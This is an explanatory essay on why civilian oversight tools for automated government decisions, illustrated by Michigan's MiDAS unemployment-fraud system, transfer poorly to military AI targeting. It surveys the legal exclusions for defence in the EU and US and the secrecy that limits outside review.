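# Why civilian oversight of automated decisions transfers poorly to military AI targeting

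## Civilian oversight of automated decisions, and how AI enters targeting

Governments use software to help decide who receives a benefit, who owes a penalty and who is investigated. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Civilian oversight means the checks that auditors, judges, regulators and the people affected apply to such decisions, many of which predate the software. Armed forces use AI to search imagery, intercepted signals and other intelligence for things and people to attack. In both settings, a program works from incomplete data about people, an official acts on the output, and a mistake harms someone other than the official. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the checks on a benefits office could also work on a targeting staff.

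Civilian oversight of automated decisions relies mainly on four tools. An impact assessment is a written study, done before a system is used, of whom it may harm and how its operators will limit the harm. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against a stated standard, using its records, data or outputs. An appeal lets the person affected contest a decision before someone with the power to change it. A regulator is a permanent public body that can require a system's operators to provide information and correct the system. Statutes such as the European Union's AI Act require some of these tools for some systems; elsewhere they are based on general administrative law.

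All four assume that someone outside the decision can find out how it was made. According to Caputo, American law has ensured this by giving authority to identifiable bodies, requiring them to state their reasons on a record, and forcing them to disclose what a reviewer needs. He calls the result "scrutability" and treats it as a precondition of accountability. Even with a complete record, a court may ask only whether the agency's reasoning was plausible, not whether the agency was right.

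### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect unemployment benefit fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a suit by claimants against the contractors. MiDAS ran on logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules, supplied by the agency.

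MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the claims that people had filed. Where the two did not match, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire, to be answered within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It made a finding of intentional fraud if the claimant did not respond or chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she said that she had not meant to give false information. The program could not distinguish a lie from a mistake. MiDAS then generated notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If nobody protested within 30 days, the finding became final and the program sent requests to intercept the person's tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency garnished wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties after she failed to answer a questionnaire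 that she says she never saw.

Many others were in her position. Another opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the same litigation describes questionnaires that the system failed to send and others that went to dormant online accounts. MiDAS was reviewing six years of past claims, and many of the claimants had long since stopped drawing benefits. Nothing else alerted them to the questionnaires.

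Many of the mismatches also came from how the agency calculated wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. The agency averaged the quarterly figure across the weeks, so someone who worked in January and lost the job in February could appear to have earned wages while collecting benefits. Partway through a later review of cases with some staff involvement, the agency attributed 72 percent of its reversals to this averaging (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

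The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the full count in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff had re-examined 62,784 fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the accused person had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the reviewers reversed 85 percent. In the other 22,589, the computer had opened the case and passed it to an investigator, and the reviewers reversed 44 percent. In total, they reversed roughly 44,000 cases, about 70 percent of those reviewed.

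A higher figure, 93 percent, circulates more widely and appeared in the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It comes from the first batch the state checked, in which 20,965 of 22,427 cases turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 85 percent figure is better for the computer-decided cases because it covers all those that nobody appealed. The state said that in most of the reversals, people had still received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS mostly erred in judging intent, which it had no way to measure.

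The 44 percent figure is in some ways more worrying, because the usual remedy for bad automated decisions is to involve a person. Here that seems to have helped, but not nearly enough. The comparison is rough, since the cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, could partly explain why people did not help more. The rules could too, since staff who made findings applied the same logic trees as the program. It was also not always clear that a person had decided anything. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. In the log, however, the word "batch", which marks an automatic change, appeared beside steps that followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

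### How the errors came to light

Before the agency automated its fraud decisions, CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy the state had hired, advised that the software should only recommend a decision for an examiner to review. The agency automated the decision anyway. Also against CSG's advice, it removed from its questionnaire the warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. CSG's advice served part of the purpose of an impact assessment and had the same weakness, because the body that commissioned it was free to disregard it. But not all of CSG's advice was cautious. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh.

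People accused of fraud by Michigan's automated unemployment system could seek a new determination by the agency, a hearing before an administrative law judge, a rehearing, review by an appellate commission, and then review in the state courts, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw). Auditors found that only 8 percent of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The reversal rate was nearly as high among computer-decided cases that nobody appealed, which suggests that people with strong cases were not the only ones wrongly accused. But few people appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 percent of the total.

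The hearings were also slow, and the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Objecting did not reliably stop the agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman objected in time to a demand for $19,910, but the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its own finding void three months later.

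Outsiders did much to expose the pattern. Two professors sent the US Department of Labor a report on their concerns and asked it to investigate, Michigan Public (2015) reported, and local television ran a series on people who faced false accusations. The state unemployment agency stopped the automatic fraud findings on August 7, 2015, after 22 months in which, according to Government Technology, MiDAS had decided cases from as far back as 2007 without human backup. The state's auditors published later, with an audit of MiDAS in February 2016 and one of claimant services in April, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Archive 2016*. The April audit, eight months after the automatic findings stopped, found that the agency needed to explain better to people why they were accused, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*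 (2016).

Federal pressure and a lawsuit then led the state to re-examine old cases, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that victims could sue the state for money, though dissenting justices thought only the legislature could create such a claim. Victims waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024). In the federal suit, two agency supervisors won immunity. The appeals court stressed that the four remaining plaintiffs had been sent notices, could have appealed at several levels, and had lost no money until months or years later. On that reading, the procedure gave those four a fair chance, but it is hard to say the same of the system as a whole, given how many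 findings stood unchallenged until the state reviewed them.

### Six conditions

The tools that eventually worked in Michigan, and the ones that failed, suggest six conditions that civilian oversight depends on. The list is provisional, comes from a single case, and is not part of any statute or standard.

1. Someone tells the affected person. A claimant who never saw the notice could not meet the 30-day deadline.
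2. There is time to review the decision before the harm becomes irreversible. Michigan could send back the money it had seized. But Cahoo and Mendyk had both filed for bankruptcy with the agency's claims among their debts, and a refund does not undo a bankruptcy.
3. A usable record exists. Wage reports, questionnaires and the "batch" entries let others reconstruct what had happened.
4. Reviewers can recognise an error. They need some ground truth, an independently established fact against which to score the output. Actual weekly wages supplied it for the averaging mistakes. Intent was harder, and reviewers had to infer it.
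5. A reviewer outside the deciding body has access. Judges, state auditors and the Labor Department all had some.
6. The reviewer can change the outcome or order a remedy. A judge could cancel a penalty, whereas CSG could only give advice.

The tools depend on these conditions to different degrees. An appeal needs all of them. An audit can proceed without the affected person's knowledge, but it is worthless without a record and a way to recognise errors. An impact assessment comes before there is any decision to record, so its value depends on the power to alter or stop the system. A regulator can make up for missing notices by looking for victims itself, if it has access and authority.

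### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

Military strikes also result from a procedure, called the targeting cycle, which runs from finding and checking a target, through legal review and approval, to the strike and the assessment of its effects. US joint doctrine divides the cycle into six phases. Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse holds rockets.

The cycle begins with the commander's objectives and guidance, which set out what the campaign is for, which kinds of target matter and what is off limits. People make these choices, which govern what any software later produces. Next, in target development, analysts establish what the warehouse is, who uses it and what stands around it, check it against a list of protected sites, and put it forward. AI enters this stage in three places. Image-recognition software can detect trucks or launchers in drone video that no analyst has time to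 watch. Other software can combine that detection with further intelligence and nominate the warehouse as a possible target. It can then rank the warehouse against hundreds of other candidates, which in practice determines what the staff look at first.

In capabilities analysis, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the damage to the surroundings. Software can propose which aircraft and which bomb to use. The commander then decides, usually with a lawyer's advice, and assigns forces. Even where AI has no formal part in that decision, it may have shaped much of the information the commander is given. Mission planning and the strike follow, with a last check that the situation has not changed. In combat assessment, the last phase of the cycle, analysts compare images from before and after the strike to help decide whether to strike again. Software can also make this comparison.

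A system can drift along this sequence. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) recount in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Project Maven began as a video analysis tool and that its operators, through experimentation, began using it for targeting. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, is the Palantir-built software that the US military uses to combine intelligence data and manage targets. Assaad and Dorsey call this drift "intention creep" and point out that approval for the old use may not cover the new one.

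Software of this kind is an AI decision-support system. It finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide, and it does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Usage is not settled, and Assaad and Dorsey at one point list decision-support systems among "AI-enabled weapon systems". The difference matters because much of the public argument and some of the rules concern only autonomous weapons. Michigan offers a loose parallel. The 40,195 cases that the computer closed by itself resemble autonomy, and the 22,589 that went to an investigator resemble decision support. The 44 percent reversal rate among the investigated cases is a reason not to assume that a human decision-maker is a safeguard. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission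 in September 2026 that the "approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported.

How much the person can do depends heavily on how much time they have. In deliberate targeting, staff prepare a strike in advance, often over days or weeks, and several people handle the warehouse file. In dynamic targeting, the target appears during operations, such as a launcher rolling out from under a bridge, and staff have to complete the same checks in hours or minutes. Mysyshyn said that in Ukraine, AI has cut decision times from hours to minutes.

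### The rules that govern an attack

The targeting cycle has to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the core of the rules below as customary law.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. A warehouse becomes a military objective if it effectively contributes to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Under the protocol, attackers in doubt about a person must presume the person is a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the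 attacker anticipates. Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians by doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the weapon and the moment that limit the harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders keep these duties whatever technology they use, and they doubt that engineers can build a proportionality judgment into software at all. They allow that AI, under proper constraints, might improve outcomes for civilians, but they worry about software that produces targets faster than anyone can verify them, which is what reports from Gaza describe.

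### A benefit denial beside a target nomination

| Condition | Denial of a benefit | Nomination of a target |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells the affected person | The agency owes a notice, though in Michigan it often went unseen | Nobody tells the person; a warning before an attack, where one comes, allows flight but no objection |
| Time before irreversible harm | 30 days to protest, and often months before collection | Days or weeks in deliberate targeting, perhaps minutes in dynamic targeting; death is final |
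| Usable record | Wage reports, forms, a log of each step | Imagery, intelligence reports and software logs, much of it secret |
| Recognisable errors | Pay records and the claimant's own account | Evidence that may lie in enemy territory or under rubble |
| Access for an outside reviewer | Judges, auditors and a federal department | Mostly reviewers inside the chain of command; outsiders see what the military releases |
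| Power to change the outcome | Reversal, refund, damages | A commander can cancel beforehand; afterwards only payment, punishment or reform remains |

Military targeting can involve more human review before action than a civilian system does. No official looked at the 40,195 computer-decided cases before MiDAS issued its findings, whereas analysts, a lawyer and a commander normally review a deliberate target before a strike. Civilian systems can act first and correct errors later because money can be returned. Targeting has to do most of its checking before the strike, so the quality of that internal checking matters more than it does in a benefits office.

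Recognising errors is where the two cases differ most, I think it is fair to say, in kind and not just in degree.

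## The laws that exclude military AI

Most laws that require civilian oversight of automated decisions do not apply to military targeting staff. Their drafters excluded defence in different words and for different reasons. Some exclusions reflect limits on the lawmaker's power to regulate, while others are policy choices that a government could reverse.

### The European exclusions

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive civilian law of its kind. It requires technical documentation, logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, and many public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies.

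Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons for excluding defence. The first is competence, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and deal with defence policy in a separate chapter. The second is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The recital justifies the national security exclusion by the member states' responsibility, the operational needs of the work and the national rules that govern it, and does not claim that international law is the more appropriate framework there.

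The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not mention armies, but Article 2(2) excludes processing "in the course of an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law". A recital gives national security as an example. The article also excludes processing by member states under the common foreign and security policy. Where either exclusion applies, the GDPR does not require an organisation to tell people how it uses their data or let them see it, and Article 22 does not limit decisions that a machine makes alone. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, the EU's Court of Justice read the first exclusion narrowly, confining it to activities that safeguard national security or belong in the same category. An army's own targeting almost certainly qualifies, but a data broker that collects phone locations in Europe still has to comply, even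 if its customer is exempt.

British law shows that a narrower exemption is possible. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, data protection rules apply to the armed forces by default. The armed forces can set many of them aside only where defence purposes require it, and they must justify doing so.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence in almost the same words, so the drafters had little choice. States may also exclude national security activities, on the understanding that these still comply with human rights law, but the defence clause has no such condition. According to the convention's explanatory report, international law continues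 to cover defence AI.

### The North American exclusions

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the results and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal. Michigan lacked several of the memorandum's safeguards, or had only weak versions of them.

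Memorandum M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal statute defines these systems by their function, which includes intelligence work, the "command and control of military forces" and the direct fulfilment of military missions, but not routine administrative tasks such as payroll. The Pentagon as a whole is therefore not exempt. The memorandum can apply to a Pentagon program that sorts job applications, but it does not apply to the Maven Smart System.

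The rationale is that national security systems have their own policy. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new policy within 90 days. The new policy is to "maximize consistency" with the civilian requirements "to the extent appropriate", so its drafters can decide how many of the civilian tools to keep.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. It applies to systems that help make an administrative decision "about a client". The directive defines an administrative decision as an exercise of statutory or Crown powers that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. That definition alone could cover much of what a military does to people, but the word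 "client" excludes targeting because it refers to people whom a department serves. The directive contains no explanation of why war should be treated differently. It concerns public services, and its stated aim is to reduce risks to clients, institutions and Canadian society.

### One product under two sets of rules

Suppose a company sells software that searches documents and images for people who match a pattern. A benefits agency wants to use it to check eligibility, and an army wants to use the same code to nominate targets.

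| Situation | EU AI Act | US memorandum M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells only to the benefits agency | High-risk duties, once they take effect | Impact assessment, testing, a route to appeal |
| The company sells only to the army, for targeting | Excluded | Excluded, as part of a national security system |
| The company sells to both | The company must make the product comply; the army's own use stays outside | The agency's use is inside, the army's outside |
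| The army adapts a product sold for civilian use | The army's use is excluded | Excluded once it is part of a national security system |
| The army lends its version to civilian officials | The officials must make sure that it complies | Inside, if a federal agency uses it outside a national security system |
| The defence ministry uses it for payroll | Uncertain; depends on whether payroll is a defence purpose | Inside, if the use is high-impact |

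For general-purpose software, the most common case is probably that the company sells to both civilian and military customers. The army then also gets the documentation and logging functions built for the civilian market. Their value is limited, because an error rate measured on benefit claims does not show how often the software will err on drone footage, and no market regulator can ask the army how it used the logs. A company can also avoid the civilian duties for a defence product by making a separate version that it sells only to the military.

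The Act is less clear about the large models that such products are built on. The exclusion in Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, but the Act places separate duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the market. It is debatable whether those duties apply to a model supplied only to armed forces.

American purchasing rules contain a similar exclusion. Under another budget office memorandum, M-26-04, a vendor selling a language model to the government may have to disclose the filters, instructions and further training it has added. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, the Pentagon issued contract templates for these rules in October 2026.

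A civilian AI product has already been put to military use. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that US forces attacking Iran used the Maven Smart System with Claude, Anthropic's commercial language model, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow Claude's use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

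The White House memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable AI that military missions depend on. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, reads this as aimed at vendors that want to limit how the government uses their products. A fair argument for the policy is that a supplier should not be able to switch off software mid-operation, and that a company's executives answer to no electorate. But a vendor's terms of use were one of the few outside constraints on the defence version of a product, and the civilian rules do not replace them.

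### What governs US military AI instead

The most developed American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in weapon systems" (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A later version that differs substantially in its algorithms, missions or targets needs another review, which is a sensible guard against the "intention creep" that Assaad and Dorsey describe.

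Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that the directive bans no type of weapon and only determines when a system needs extra scrutiny. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the text leaves "appropriate" undefined, and that the 2023 revision replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will".

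The directive provides little oversight of decision-support software. It does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that ranks targets for an analyst seems to fit that description. This is arguable, because the directive's glossary defines semi-autonomous weapons to include some that cue or prioritise targets for an operator, who then selects them. If targeting software is part of such a weapon, the rules on testing and clear displays apply to it, but the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. On either reading, a system like Maven can avoid needing approval from the three senior officials as long as a person picks the targets.

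Several analysts want to close this gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes enhanced oversight based on a system's behaviour rather than its label. The proposal covers any system that depends on machine learning with risks such as misidentifying targets, and that has some autonomy in deciding or advising on lethal force, whether or not a human oversees it. That would include many decision-support systems, but it would also cover so much software that the Pentagon would need many more reviewers than three senior officials.

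Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's own personnel. Civilians at risk from a strike cannot invoke it, and outsiders cannot easily judge how well it works. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive's review. The text may also change soon, because the White House ordered an update by early September 2026 and annual reassessments after that. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new version would guard against harm from AI targeting recommendations as well as from autonomous weapons. In mid-September, after the deadline, Military Times was still citing the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's rule.

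For a time, the United States had something closer to civilian oversight for national security AI. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and the framework issued with it required agencies to assess the risks and impact of high-impact systems. It also barred them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained staff oversaw the estimates. That rule applied directly to decision support, because casualties are estimated well before anyone releases a weapon. But it too was an internal rule that could be waived and that outsiders had no right to enforce.

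President Trump revoked the memorandum "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026. The replacement keeps general commitments to testing and lawful use and holds commanders accountable for civil liberties obligations. It leaves the details to a classified annex and to policies that agencies have not yet written, and it expressly creates no right enforceable in court.

Opinions differ on how much this changed. EPIC, a privacy group, dismissed the memorandum's assurances about rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Three Democratic senators also criticised the revocation, according to Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use*. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw more caution, at least compared with the administration's earlier approach to AI companies.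 On targeting, the critics have the stronger case so far, because the public rules have lost a specific condition on casualty estimates and a promise of future policy is not an adequate substitute.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued in January 2026, also mostly favors speed. As an order from the Secretary, it has authority inside the department. It calls for an "AI-first" force and directs officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, which prevents vendors from setting limits tighter than the law. It creates a board that can waive requirements not found in statute, which include much of the oversight described here.

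The Pentagon's older guidance on responsible AI, a 2021 memo with six tenets, is still relevant but even weaker. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a Government Accountability Office review found that projects followed the tenets unevenly, and the office's Alissa Czyz, who worked on the review, told a reporter that "it's not a department instruction".

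Only Congress could make such rules hard for the next administration to undo. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October 2026 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails into the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

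### British policy and the United Nations

The UK Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. This internal rulebook covers AI across defence, including decision-support systems that are not weapons. Teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. JSP 936 has broader coverage than Directive 3000.09, but its enforcement is much the same because the ministry writes the rules, applies them and can rewrite them without Parliament.

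The split between weapons and decision support has led to two separate discussions at the United Nations. A group of government experts has spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its current mandate is to draft elements of a possible instrument for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result, and the mandate does not commit any state to a binding treaty.

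Decision support is discussed separately, in talks on AI in the military domain more broadly. Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, states, companies and campaigners met in Geneva in June 2026 for what the UN called informal exchanges. Human Rights Watch asked governments there for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and for accessible ways to obtain a remedy, but the exchanges had no power to impose either. States have also signed voluntary statements, including the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which explicitly covers decision-support systems but is not binding. Human Rights Watch worries that the abstract talk of responsibility in such statements may obscure states' existing duties.

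### Is IHL the better-suited law?

Those existing duties are the main defence of the exclusions, and a stronger one than it may sound. Civilian administrative law assumes that an official owes the affected person reasons and a hearing. In war, an army may lawfully kill an enemy fighter without either. A law written for benefit claims offers no useful guidance on when such killing is permissible, whereas IHL consists largely of rules about it. The IHL duty to verify a target is also the same whether an analyst or a program nominated it, so IHL does not have the gap around decision support found in Directive 3000.09. And a commander who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime, which carries heavier penalties than any in the AI Act.

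International humanitarian law (IHL) may even set demanding requirements for the software. Human Rights Watch argues that attackers cannot take proper precautions with a system whose effects they cannot anticipate, which makes testing part of the legal duty. It also argues that a force that adopts AI to act faster cannot then use lack of time to excuse poor checks. The second argument is attractive but not settled law, because IHL requires "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones.

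A legal duty does not guarantee compliance. Michigan's residents had a constitutional right to due process all along, but the errors of MiDAS came out because people outside the agency could examine cases and put pressure on it. IHL creates few such outside checks. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent and report breaches, and it requires states to provide legal advisers and review new weapons under Article 36. States that break the rules are liable for compensation. The protocol also provides for an international fact-finding commission, but the commission generally needs the consent of the states involved. It was established in 1991 and did not carry out its first mission until 2017. No IHL body routinely inspects targeting systems, and a person wrongly placed on a target list has nowhere to object.

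International humanitarian law binds how states deploy military AI, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that "no binding standards exist" for how states design, validate or deploy it. Their claim is closer to true for design and validation, where the law sets few requirements for how accurate a system must be or what its operators must record.

IHL applies in armed conflict, but the national security exclusions also cover peacetime surveillance and intelligence work, some of which later contributes to target lists. The argument that IHL is the better law does not apply to this peacetime work, so human rights law and domestic intelligence law have to govern it instead.

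The argument from IHL establishes which standard should decide whether a strike was lawful, but it does not rule out checks by people outside the chain of command. Requiring armed forces to keep logs, or to let an inspector with a security clearance test a system, would break no rule of IHL and could help a commander comply with it. The EU can reasonably answer that defence was not its to regulate, though its member states remain free to create such checks themselves. The United States cannot give that answer, because the same government writes both the civilian and the military rules and briefly applied some of the same tools to both. The harder objection to outside checks is practical, since an inspector would have to see target files, intelligence sources and software that armed forces go to great lengths to hide.

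## Secrecy and what an outside reviewer can see

Several separate obstacles can keep a reviewer from seeing how a targeting decision was made. Officials classify the intelligence behind it, and an allied state may control part of that intelligence. The software company protects its code and data as trade secrets. The model may be too complex for anyone to explain. A security clearance gets a reviewer past the classification but doesn't make the model any less complex, though people tend to call all of these obstacles secrecy.

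### Who can remove each obstacle

Classification protects sources and methods, meaning the informants, intercepts and sensors that supply intelligence and the ways analysts use them. In the United States, the official who classified a document can declassify it, as can a superior or the president, and Congress can order agencies to review documents for release. An agency can also give a reviewer a clearance and show her the file without publishing it. Without declassification or a clearance, she can't see the evidence. In the warehouse example, she would know that a bomb hit a building, but not whether the staff had drone footage of rockets or one informant's word. A lawsuit may not get her the evidence either, since the government can invoke the state secrets privilege. Classification is much less of an obstacle inside the Pentagon. One directive gives the department's own intelligence oversight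 official "complete and unrestricted access" whatever the classification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD*.

Allies usually share intelligence on condition that the recipient gets their consent before passing it on or using it for another purpose. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, calls this the third party rule and warns that services also use it to keep oversight bodies away from anything involving international cooperation. American agencies similarly mark a report ORCON when its originator must approve any further sharing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) tells agencies to apply the marking case by case. Only the originator can lift such a restriction, so a parliament that can compel its own ministers may still have to ask a foreign service for permission.

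An ally can carry out an air strike with little access to the intelligence behind it. In 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. An independent committee led by Winnie Sorgdrager delivered its report on the strike to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2025) almost ten years later. The Dutch had no intelligence of their own and could not verify what the Americans told them, Just Security recounts. The committee concluded that they had too little access to their partners' intelligence, according to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. In another Dutch strike, which killed two families, US Central Command had gathered the intelligence, planned the target and estimated the risk to civilians seven weeks earlier, Just Security reported.

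Hawija predates Project Maven by two years. An ally that received a target nomination from Maven today would have the same problem and would also not know what the software had contributed. A reviewer in the ally's capital could check only what her own country did with the information it received.

A vendor can waive its trade secrets, and a government can demand disclosure in the contract, most easily before it signs. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify a mission system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should let the government know which version is running, but the memorandum does not require disclosure of training data. Without that data, a reviewer cannot tell whether a model learned to recognise rocket trucks from pictures of the right country or season, and so cannot tell whether the company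 should have foreseen a mistake in the field.

No one can make an opaque model understandable just by ordering it. An auditor could read the if-then rules in MiDAS line by line, but an image-recognition model is a very large set of numbers, and even its engineers usually cannot say why it labeled certain pixels "launcher". Researchers can recover parts of the explanation, and an army could choose a simpler model, though it might be less accurate. If the model stays opaque, a reviewer cannot learn the reason for a nomination, but she can still test the model on images whose contents she knows and count its mistakes. Opacity is therefore a bigger problem for an appeal, which depends on why the system picked a particular person, than for an audit, which can use the system's error rate.

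### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article that previews her 2025 book, University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks describes secretive national security decision-making as one black box and opaque AI as another inside it. The public cannot see classified decisions, so it relies on congressional committees, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general to review them on its behalf. Congress is already short of staff and expertise, and judges already mostly defer to the executive. Once AI shapes a decision, even the officials who brief these overseers may not know why the system recommended what it did. That makes it harder to establish whether the decision was lawful or sensible, and who is to blame if it wasn't.

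Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, which people with other perspectives and ambitions can help correct. Her argument does not assume that officials act in bad faith. If she is right, outside review helps the armed forces as well as the public.

Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reported that Martin Lederman of Georgetown University questioned at the panel whether AI, if generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. This is a good objection, since reviewers cannot inspect an informant's reasoning either. But it assumes that the AI is accurate, which outsiders cannot check while the test results are secret.

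Most of Deeks's remedies go through Congress. She proposes a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that governs covert action, and regular reports to Congress. A joint committee on AI with permanent staff would supply the missing expertise. Within the executive, she wants an interagency process to review high-risk tools, like the one Presidents Obama and Biden set up for targeted killings. According to Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Deeks's book also calls for a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, an expert oversight board and "radical transparency" about how the military tests its systems and trains people to resist automation bias. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, recounts that by March 2026 Deeks was suggesting that the president should have to approve high-risk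 uses. Deeks favours procedural rules because people can agree on them more easily than on substance, and she doubts that treaties will achieve much.

Faiza Patel, who co-directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, agrees with the diagnosis but doubts that some of the remedies fit. The laws on covert action and war powers assume distinct events that the president can report. A system that supports battlefield command may produce outputs continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of them it wants to hear about. Patel also asks whether legislators would need case studies or simulations to understand such a system, and whether they or their staff could evaluate that material.

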